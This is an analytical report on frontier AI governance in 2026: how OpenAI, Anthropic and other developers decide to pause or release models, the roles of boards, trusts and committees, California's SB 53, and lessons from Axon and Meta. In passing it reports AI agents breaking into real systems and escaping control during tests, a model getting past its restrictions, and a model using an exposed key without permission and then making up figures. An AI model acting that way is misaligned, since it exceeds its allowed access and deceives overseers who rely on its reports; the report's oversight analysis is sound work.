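OpenAI made several separate pauses, which news reports have sometimes treated as one. Immediately after the incident, the company stopped its most capable models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work piece by piece and restarted what it judged safe. For two weeks, it also halted reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

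The second reason for caution was the finding on 7 August that Astra, which had played no part in the attack, might have "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Internal work with Astra stopped only where it did not meet the new security controls.

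On 18 August OpenAI announced these steps, along with new monitoring rules and an estimate of what the monitoring costs. The two-week halt had ended by then, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. Four days later it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model it had placed at that level, and declared the safeguards good enough for release. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

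A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was a few weeks late because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and because of extra safety work. OpenAI's own posts describe a narrower pause, in which some training stopped while other work continued. The company first planned to give Astra's most advanced cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers. It has since released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra.

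OpenAI has not said who ordered any of this. In its posts, the company wrote "we paused" and "we restarted" without naming a person, a committee or a vote. Under the Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he had designated would normally have made the decisions. The committee could have demanded the pause or approved the restart, but there is no public evidence that it did either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay to Astra, which suggests that the government did not order it.

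Who ordered the pause matters for the next one. If Altman ordered this one, he could also end it when competitive pressure grew. If the committee required it, the company would presumably have needed the committee's agreement to restart, and that committee may not consider revenue. OpenAI published Astra's scores on several tests within days of the restart. It could also have disclosed who decided, on what evidence, and whether anyone disagreed, without revealing anything useful to hackers.

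Whether OpenAI followed its own rule is also debatable. For a model with Critical cyber capabilities, the Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Fortune (2026) describes this as a commitment to pause. Yet on 7 August OpenAI paused only part of the work on Astra.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from May 2026, explains that the company has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out. It would therefore not be very convincing for OpenAI to argue that it did not yet know whether Astra was Critical. A better argument is that OpenAI kept the rule because the new security controls were the missing specification, so work that met them could continue. But the controls appeared in blog posts written under pressure. The framework itself still had no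 Critical standard when the large run restarted, and the people who needed that standard were also writing it.

Even so, OpenAI did delay an important product and hold back its largest training run, apparently without any outside order. It paused its most capable training again after another model got past its restrictions in September. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in an essay published on 30 November that the second pause had put the company at a real competitive disadvantage. Leadership can evidently stop work when it wants to, but nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee do so against leadership's wishes.

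### Staff, overlapping boards and an old framework

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report is the fullest public check on whether OpenAI has kept its promises to the attorneys general. Staff at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI, wrote the report. They regard the restructuring as a major loss for the public, but they rate OpenAI as compliant, or presume that it is, on most of the terms. Their main complaints concern whether the nonprofit can use its powers in practice.

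The committee's members are part-time directors, and the coalition found no public evidence that anyone at the nonprofit oversees the company full-time. The nonprofit made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give out grants. During the Musk trial, Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant that the nonprofit has no role in oversight. But the people who do safety work report to the executives the committee is supposed to check.

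Under the memorandum, the company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore act now if the committee is short of staff. For example, if the committee asked for ten engineers with access to test logs and the board backed the request, the company would have no right to refuse.

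The second complaint concerns that board. In September, all of the nonprofit's ten directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The coalition counts six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. For example, D'Angelo's Quora is a large customer, and two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run banks that buy OpenAI's products. Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each, taught by the company's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

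OpenAI defends the overlap between its boards as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". This has some merit, because the directors of 2023 knew too little about the company they controlled, and people who sit on both boards will hear more. The duty to consider only the mission also applies on both boards, so in theory a director should reach the same decision about safety on either one. But directors may discuss a share sale in one meeting and delaying the product that supports the share price in the next, and few people can keep the first discussion from influencing the second.

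The third complaint is about the Preparedness Framework. Besides the yearly review, OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. By September it was 17 months old and did not describe the new corporate structure or the committee's power to halt a release, so an employee checking who could stop a launch would get an incomplete answer.

The coalition also worries about the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet California and EU rules. In California, a company that breaks this framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But the framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released, and the coalition points out that it omits the rule about halting development at the Critical level. That rule mattered most in August 2026, but it appears only in the document that carries no such penalty.

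OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and deliberately goes beyond what the law requires. The newer document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on deployments, which supports OpenAI's claim that it has not abandoned the framework, but the description there is outdated. In August the company promised to revise the framework to cover training as well as release.

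### What has changed since September 2026

The memorandum gave the nonprofit a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, was not on the company's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October, reports that the nonprofit appointed Paul Christiano on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. His appointment brought the number of such directors to two out of eleven, which the report card describes as meeting the minimum requirement but not its intent.

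Christiano's appointment probably matters more for the committee, which he also joined. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) until 2021 and later advised the US government's AI testing centre. If the other members are the same as in late 2025, the committee now has five members, three of whom sit on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation says Christiano attends that board's meetings as a non-voting observer. He has also kept his government post, where he must stay out of anything to do with OpenAI and out of all model evaluations.

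OpenAI agreed to publish a report on its mission at least once a year. The first year after the restructuring ended in late October 2026, but there is no sign that a report had appeared by early December. The memorandum sets no date for the first one, so OpenAI might argue that it is not late. The most useful things the report could contain are still those the coalition asked for: when the committee had stopped or delayed a model, what the committee had been told before the Hugging Face attack, and how many people work for the committee.

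OpenAI also does not seem to have published a revised Preparedness Framework. Instead, it has added other safeguards around the existing one. In September it introduced a procedure for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave, sometimes before it has fully fixed the problem. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* reports that OpenAI began with six cases. One model had used an exposed password-like key without permission while answering a routine question, then made up the figures it could not find.

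In November OpenAI also let four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, begin work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their job as evaluating its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. The arrangement includes rules for resolving disputes and publishing results. Assessors on site could notice a problem like the one in May 2026 much sooner than a part-time director. But their role is advisory, so someone at OpenAI would still have to act on their findings.

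California sued OpenAI on the day the company announced those assessments. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, named both the company and the nonprofit as defendants. The complaint alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its tests poorly and misled the public about its safety practices. It also alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

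No court has ruled on these claims. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the suit seems to single out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Other developers' models have also broken into real systems during tests, but that does not address the allegation about the warning signs, which concerns what OpenAI knew and did in this case.

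Bonta's office negotiated the memorandum, but the reported claims in its new suit are based on California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The memorandum may have been a poor basis for the suit. It sends disputes to the same San Francisco court, but it sets no penalties and covers releases in much more detail than tests. The suit's fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant are small for a company of OpenAI's size. Even 1,000 proven violations would cost each defendant only $2.5 million. Bonta has also asked for court orders that would make OpenAI end the alleged practices. If the court grants them, OpenAI's leadership could not lift those restrictions on its own, whereas it could lift the pauses of 2026.

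## How do Anthropic and other frontier developers divide these powers?

OpenAI has not disclosed who ordered its pauses in 2026. Anthropic specifies in advance that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to accept the risk of new models. An outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can choose most of the company's directors, but it has a vote on the risk of the models themselves in only one special case.

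### Two people approve, and the board hears afterwards

Anthropic's safety framework is its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Version 3.4, which appears to be current, took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering what its models can do, which safeguards it uses, how much risk remains, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

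Anthropic's experts draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the officer then make the "ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is adequate and whether any resulting plans to develop or deploy models may go ahead. After deciding, they promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Trust. A director who disagrees therefore has to get the decision reversed, which is harder than withholding consent.

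The exception is marginal risk analysis, Anthropic's term for the argument that its models add relatively little danger because other companies' systems pose similar dangers. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. The extra check makes sense because the argument is easy to make. If five developers sell models that could help a terrorist, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would leave four others, so all five models stay on sale.

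The check has two weaknesses. First, the policy does not specify who judges whether the argument played a "major role". The officer makes judgement calls about what the policy means, so the two people who want approval may also decide whether anyone else must approve. Second, the trustees could end up voting on a model that customers have been using for months, because Anthropic does not publish a Risk Report with each release and the reports cover models that are already public. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not mention board or Trust approval of that analysis.

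The officer's other powers include reviewing major contracts and checking that the policy has enough resources. Staff who think the company has broken the policy can tell the officer or an executive who does not report to the officer. Any complaint about the officer's own conduct must go to at least one director. The board gets quarterly updates on all such reports. About once a year, an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound. The policy does not specify what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree, or protect the officer's job if they do.

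### Outside reviewers and the Trust's new powers

Version 3.2, from April 2026, expanded the Trust's role. According to Anthropic's version history (2026), the trustees can now request an outside review of a Risk Report, the reviewers need their approval, and the company must brief them regularly. Two months earlier, Anthropic had promised only to consult them about reviewers.

The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there. They see almost the whole report and may publish anything about it except confidential details. Anthropic must arrange a review, even if the Trust doesn't ask for one, when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information an expert would need to judge the risk.

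These reviews are advisory and may come late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of submitting it to the board and the Trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the officer will ordinarily have decided by then, so the comments could arrive more than five weeks after the decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to finish outside reviews before the board and the Trust consider a report.

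Employees provide another check, which version 3.4 weakened slightly. Anthropic used to promise the full report to all staff with regular security clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a lightly edited version to the rest. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so it could keep this promise by showing the full report to fewer than 4 per cent of them. Anthropic says it made the change because some facts are important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share widely in a growing company.

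### What the Trust controls

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that this legal form does not make them answerable to the public. The Trust is meant to fill that gap. It has five seats, for people with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety and national security. Its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors in consultation with the company, according to Anthropic's announcement of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's appointment to the Trust.

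Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law academic he interviewed, calls the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The Trust's main power comes from a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors, but it has not always used this power. It can fill four of the board's seven seats. One of the four became vacant when Jay Kreps resigned in May 2026 and was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Amodei. Under the company's charter at the time, the chief executive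 normally broke ties. Because the trustees had not filled the seat, the Trust's directors could not have outvoted Amodei's side of the board for about five months.

Much of the Trust's legal basis was secret until Anthropic prepared to go public. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) described a trust that could block important decisions under undisclosed terms. Four days later, on 26 October, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirmed the Trust's power to elect a majority of the board. It also disclosed a new share for the seven founders, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

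The founders' share was added after the first draft, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). If the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to everyone else's shares. The share has no fixed expiry date, but it disappears once most of the founders have left. Directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder.

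If two reports on Anthropic's IPO filings are right, the Trust's board majority also depends on the founders, because without their agreement it can be sure of only three votes in seven. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the Trust elects three directors outright and other shareholders elect three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but it cannot appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, a co-founder and Dario's sister, sits on the committee. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, also mentions extra approval requirements for one seat.

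### Who could change or enforce the Trust

A large enough majority of shareholders has always been able to amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' agreement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) described this power as a "failsafe" against trustees who misused their position, and said the required majority would grow over time, as the technology became more powerful.

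The 2026 documents still allow the Trust to be overruled by the founders and employees together, according to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees receive their own class of shares, which vote only on certain special matters, mostly in proportion to the stock that staff have pledged to charity. Giving founders and employees this power is probably safer than giving it to outside investors, who have the most to gain from a quick release. But it leaves the Trust weakest in a dispute with the founders, who also run the company and approve its models.

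Few outside investors could sue to enforce the trust agreement if Anthropic ignored it. Sharma reports that an investor or group must first hold at least 10 per cent of the relevant votes for a year, and must keep that stake throughout the lawsuit. At the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, a tenth of the whole company would be worth $150 billion, though the required stake would be somewhat smaller because some shares have no vote. The trustees, the company and the founders can also enforce the agreement. Shareholders may have other legal remedies, such as oversight claims under Delaware law.

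### Choosing directors is slower than stopping a model

If the trustees learned that Amodei and the officer had approved a model the trustees considered dangerous, they could request an outside review or urge the directors to order a delay. If the directors refused, the Trust could replace some of them, and a new majority could then dismiss the chief executive. These steps could take weeks, while a release takes minutes. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the prospectus gives the Trust no power to dismiss Amodei directly.

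OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release directly. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee that helps oversee the models' safety and security. In October, its members were Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The public accounts of the filing do not mention a power to stop a release, and Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule requiring management to defer to the board on such decisions.

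The Trust gets advance warning of some events. For example, under the charter in force in October, Anthropic had to notify the Trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. This is useful because the Trust's directors can object before the company does something it can't undo. The same notice before a major release would make the Trust's power to choose directors much more relevant to safety.

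Thezvi argues that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. That may be a little harsh, since trustees can take expert advice and now have a say over outside reviews. But someone good at choosing directors may not be able to tell whether a safety test was useful, and the Trust's new powers depend on trustees knowing when to ask for a second opinion.

### A pause that depends on competitors

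Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a public commitment, in force until February 2026, not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied whether or not rivals did the same.

Version 3.0 replaced this with promises that depend partly on other companies. They apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress by automating research.

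| Situation | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close. | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments. | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. | To make a serious effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
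| A competitor has such a model and weak safeguards. | No specific promise to delay |

The last situation is the most worrying, and perhaps the most likely. The July revision also narrowed what counts as highly capable. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace, but AI researchers' new tools bring it back to normal. The tools have doubled the pace, but progress is no faster than usual, so the model does not cross the threshold and the promises to delay do not apply. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should mark the start of runaway improvement, and steady progress is not a sign of that.

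Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that if one developer pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace. The developer that pauses also loses its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It still recommends stricter safeguards for the whole industry, ideally with outside bodies judging whether each developer's safety case is adequate.

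Like OpenAI's rule about a rival's release, this reasoning is strongest for misuse, because attackers can switch models. It is weaker for accidents inside the company, because each developer adds its own risk. Suppose three developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of a model. The chance of at least one accident is about 5.9 per cent, and it falls to about 4 per cent if one developer pauses and the other two carry on as before. The benefit disappears only if the pause makes the others much more reckless, or if the paused company's research would have made them safer.

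The policy also affects what other companies feel free to do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI, raises the worry that rivals will use the change to weaken their own commitments. If every developer waits for the others to pause, none will, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic says governments should solve this problem with rules for all developers. That is probably the right long-term aim, but it leaves the problem unsolved until such rules exist.

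After readers questioned version 3.0, Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The policy now adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even when none of its specific promises apply. A company is always free to pause, so the added wording gives nobody a new power and gives outsiders nothing to hold Anthropic to. The policy is also easy to revise. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust, which has no veto. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

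Sharma suggests that investors ask whether a company could afford a 90-day delay. Anthropic probably could. According to figures quoted by thezvi, it must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft $252 billion in total for computing, even if the computing goes unused, or about $6 billion every 90 days if spread evenly over ten years. The company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and it could keep using most of the computing to serve existing customers. Losing ground to rivals would cost more. By thezvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to them unless its models help build their successors, which is the capability covered by its promises to delay.

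### How five other developers decide

Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta, xAI and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, have also published safety frameworks. The table uses their 2025 versions. Companies revise these documents often, so later versions may divide the work differently.

| Company | Who recommends or reviews | Who decides | What would stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Staff prepare a response plan and a safety case. | A suitable governance body, such as its AGI Safety Council | The governance body does not accept the safety case for general release. |
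| Microsoft | Staff submit test results and a recommendation. | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The company cannot reduce a risk enough, in which case it pauses development and deployment. |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other specialists as needed | A leadership team | The model reaches a "critical" level of risk that Meta cannot reduce, so development stops. |
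| xAI | Risk owners for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control | No named approver | Continuing to run a system would unjustifiably raise the chance of a catastrophe, so xAI shuts it down temporarily. |
| G42 | Technical staff assess the model. | A governance board of four officials, including the general counsel and the head of technology risk | G42 cannot secure the model well enough, so it pauses further development. |

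Microsoft's framework is fairly clear that executives make the final decision, but it sets no limit on how far down they can delegate it. Google DeepMind lists several councils that could approve a plan without specifying which one must, so an employee who thought a launch was unsafe might have to find out which council was in charge before objecting. xAI assigns people to manage risks but doesn't specify who may accept them, which is the same gap the insurer had.

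G42's board is unusual because its members' job titles are public and none of them obviously runs a product. But everyone with a role in the table works for the developer in question. None of these frameworks has an equivalent of Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI committee chaired by a director from outside the company's own board.

Like Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta link their safeguards to what other developers do. Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company's adoption of some protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Meta's thresholds concern threats that its model would "uniquely enable", so a rival's release of an equally dangerous model could take Meta's model below the threshold.

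### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, a French non-profit, grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The criteria cover how a company finds, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. The governance criteria include whether each risk has an owner, whether managers have a risk committee, and whether the company has rules for deciding to go ahead or stop.

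The twelve companies' overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that combined their best practices would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the improvement could come from copying one another. Most companies also failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development, or to quantify how much risk they would tolerate.

The scores assess only documents, so a company could write an excellent rule and ignore it, or have a cautious head of research who stops dangerous work without any written rule. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and a nuclear plant's paperwork may not suit a software company. They predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, so they don't show whether the new policy is better. The study is most useful for finding missing commitments. If a framework doesn't name anyone who can refuse a launch, an employee or regulator has little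 to cite when nobody refuses one.

### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk.

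The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively internally, and which internal governance practices ensure that staff carry out these processes. The company must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. Employees must have an anonymous way to report dangers, and officers and directors must receive those reports at least quarterly, which would make it harder for a board to claim it didn't know about a problem.

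SB 53 lets each company decide how to divide these powers. It does not require a board vote, an independent risk officer or anyone with authority to order a pause. A developer could comply by writing that its chief executive makes every decision, then following that rule. But if it writes that a committee must approve each release, skipping the committee breaks the law, and the attorney general can seek a penalty. This gives written commitments some force, but it may also encourage developers to commit to less.

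Anthropic handles SB 53 in a separate compliance document and treats the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. California can therefore enforce the rule that the Trust must approve certain Risk Reports as part of the framework only if the compliance document also contains it. The law also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so Anthropic could not lawfully tell the public that the trustees had approved a report they had never seen.

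## Is advice enough without the right to decide?

Many of the people who examine AI systems can only advise. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and Anthropic's outside reviewers may comment weeks after the company has decided. The argument for giving someone a binding right has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The people who gain from launching an AI system do not bear all the harm it may do.
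2. An adviser can change what those people believe about the harm, but not what they stand to gain or lose.
3. So when their interests conflict with those of the people at risk, only a binding right in someone else's hands will change the outcome.

The premises are true of most companies, but the conclusion is a little too strong.

### A launch worth 10 and a harm of 200

Suppose a launch is worth 10 to the executive who decides on it. It might also cause harm of 200, of which the executive would bear a tenth, or 20, through a fine, a lost bonus or a damaged career. The executive and someone who counted all the harm would stop the launch at very different points:

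Executive: chance of harm × 20 > 10, so chance of harm > 50%

Someone who counts all the harm: chance of harm × 200 > 10, so chance of harm > 5%

Now suppose an adviser correctly shows that the chance of harm is 20 per cent, not 2 per cent as the executive had thought. The executive accepts this but still launches, because they expect to lose 4 and gain 10. The expected harm to everyone is 40, so the launch leaves people 30 worse off on balance. The advice would have changed the decision only if it had raised the executive's estimate above 50 per cent.

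The range in which advice fails depends on the figures. If customers also gain 30 from the launch, someone who counted everyone's gains and losses would stop only above 20 per cent. An executive who was legally liable for half the harm would stop above 10 per cent, and one who was liable for all of it would stop above 5 per cent. A binding right is not the only remedy, because changing what the decider stands to lose can also work, but advice alone provides neither.

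A veto can also go to the wrong person. An officer who gains nothing from a launch but takes the blame for any harm has a reason to stop every system that carries any risk.

| Chance of harm | Expected harm | The executive | A veto holder who ignores benefits | Someone who counts everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | Launches | Stops | Launches |
| 20% | 40 | Launches | Stops | Stops |
| 60% | 120 | Stops | Stops | Stops |

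This excess caution can do more damage than having no veto. Suppose a company proposes 100 launches, of which 90 have a 1 per cent chance of harm and ten have a 20 per cent chance. The executive launches them all, for a net gain of 420 (90 × 8, minus 10 × 30). Someone who weighed both benefits and harms would launch only the 90 safer systems and gain 720. A veto holder who ignores benefits blocks all 100 and gains nothing. Blocking everything is better than launching everything only if more than 21 of the launches are risky. The holder of a veto should therefore be accountable for blocking useful systems as well as for allowing harmful ones.

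### A right without information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its economic model, a subordinate investigates several projects and recommends one. The superior can investigate too, but this takes time and effort. Some of the projects would be disastrous, so she won't pick one blindly. If she has learned nothing herself, she approves the recommendation as long as she expects it to be better for her than doing nothing. The subordinate then has real authority without the right to decide.

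Suppose a company's directors have the formal right to decide every proposal but learn enough to judge only one in five for themselves, while its managers understand nine in ten. The directors make their own choice 20 per cent of the time. They accept the managers' recommendation in 72 per cent of cases (0.8 × 0.9), and in the other 8 per cent nobody knows enough to act.

A veto over the 100 launches could be just as ineffective if its holder weighs harms and benefits properly but cannot tell the ten risky systems from the other 90. The average launch is worth 4.2, so the holder would approve them all, and the net gain would be 420, the same as with no veto. Good information would raise the gain to 720.

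Aghion and Tirole expect superiors to lose real authority when they have too much to oversee or must decide urgently. They note that directors who get involved only when the annual report reaches them usually have to approve it. A safety committee that first sees a model a few days before launch would be in a similar position.

A veto may also reduce the information its holder receives. In the model, a subordinate whose aims differ enough from his superior's may tell her less, for fear that she will use the information to overrule him. When their aims are close enough, her authority can lead him to tell her more. A product team might therefore be franker with a safety adviser than with an officer who can cancel its launch. Giving the officer direct access to test logs would help, because the officer would depend less on what the team chose to report.

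The distinction also shows how an adviser can be powerful. A chief executive who knows little about biological weapons may follow a biologist's recommendation almost automatically if the two want roughly the same thing. The model is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens in companies.

Formal authority also depends on people being willing to obey it. Herbert Simon, whose definition of authority Aghion and Tirole start from, wrote that workers permit a boss to exercise authority within limits. OpenAI's directors reached those limits in 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive and most of the staff threatened to leave in response.

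### The resignations at Axon

Axon makes Taser stun weapons and is the dominant US supplier of police body cameras. It had an AI Ethics Board of twelve academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers, who knew their role was advisory. In 2019 the board recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to sell it. Techdirt's *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) pointed out that the company had added the words "at this time". San Francisco had just banned police use of the technology, so Axon probably lost little by following the advice.

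Advice had less effect when it opposed a project the chief executive wanted. In May 2022, after more than a year of study, the ethics board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. According to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a summary by former members, the board took the chance of saving lives seriously. Most members still thought the trial irresponsible because some police agencies fail to enforce their own rules.

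Later that month a gunman attacked a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones for schools and other public places, a use the ethics board had never considered. Nine of the board's twelve members resigned four days later. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) says they had "pleaded with the company to pull back", and that Axon had bypassed its commitment to consult them.

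Axon halted its Taser drone project as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations and the publicity around them stopped the project after the board's vote had failed to, but only temporarily. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports that by April 2023 the company was again describing armed robots as something to explore, and that in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. Axon had not shipped any Taser drones by then. It had replaced the ethics board with a council led by one of its own executives. Axon's *Connected for Safety* (2026), a November press release, calls this council independent and says it provides "ongoing input and feedback", but does not mention any power to block a product.

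Axon also returned to facial recognition. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with watch lists of about 7,000 people, according to the Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Smith called the test early-stage research and said the technology had become much more accurate. Better accuracy may be a good reason to reconsider advice from 2019, but Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon had not published the evaluations behind Smith's claim. If the 2019 recommendation had been binding, Axon would have had to convince someone outside its management before starting the test.

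The case fits the argument only partly. Smith said he wanted to save lives, and four of the twelve advisers supported the trial, so the dispute wasn't simply between people who would profit and people who would suffer. A veto would have blocked the trial despite that support. Its scope would also have mattered, because a veto over trials might not have stopped Smith from announcing a different product, whereas a rule that Axon needed consent before starting development would have.

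### Binding rulings and optional advice at Meta

Meta's Oversight Board offers a better comparison, because the same body both makes decisions for the company and advises it. The board reviews Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and under its charter, its rulings on whether a particular post stays up are binding. It also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta doesn't have to follow, though it must respond publicly to each recommendation within 60 days.

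Meta, then called Facebook, carried out the Oversight Board's first rulings at once in January 2021, but Clegg (2021), in *Facebook’s Response to the Oversight Board’s First Set of Recommendations*, promised action on 11 of the 17 recommendations that came with them. Five years later, the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* says that Meta has kept its commitment to honour the rulings. The record on recommendations is harder to summarise, so the table gives the figures for August 2025 from the Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

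| What happened to the recommendation | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows that Meta implemented it | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows that Meta partly implemented it | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without publishing proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined it | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed it | 26 | 8% |

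The numbers add up to 315, so two recommendations are missing. The report's headline figure for recommendations "implemented, in progress or Meta reports as work it already does" is 74 per cent, although the first four rows come to 77 per cent. The five-year report simply says that Meta has implemented 75 per cent. Published evidence shows that Meta has fully implemented only 19 per cent, or 34 per cent if partial implementation is included. Meta may have finished or nearly finished some of the others, but outsiders can't tell.

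Meta complies with all of the Oversight Board's binding decisions and a third of its recommendations, but the two also differ in how much they ask of the company. Obeying a ruling on one post requires almost nothing of Meta, while a recommendation may require new software or change the treatment of millions of posts. Meta gave the board the final say where Meta had least to lose. The board issued 65 decisions in 2024, about one for every 8,600 appeals it received. In 31 of these cases, Meta had already reversed its original decision before the board ruled.

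Some of the Oversight Board's optional advice had far wider effects than a ruling on a single post could have. On the Board's recommendation, Meta started labelling images, video and audio made or altered with AI. Over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users viewed more than 360 million pieces of content with these labels.

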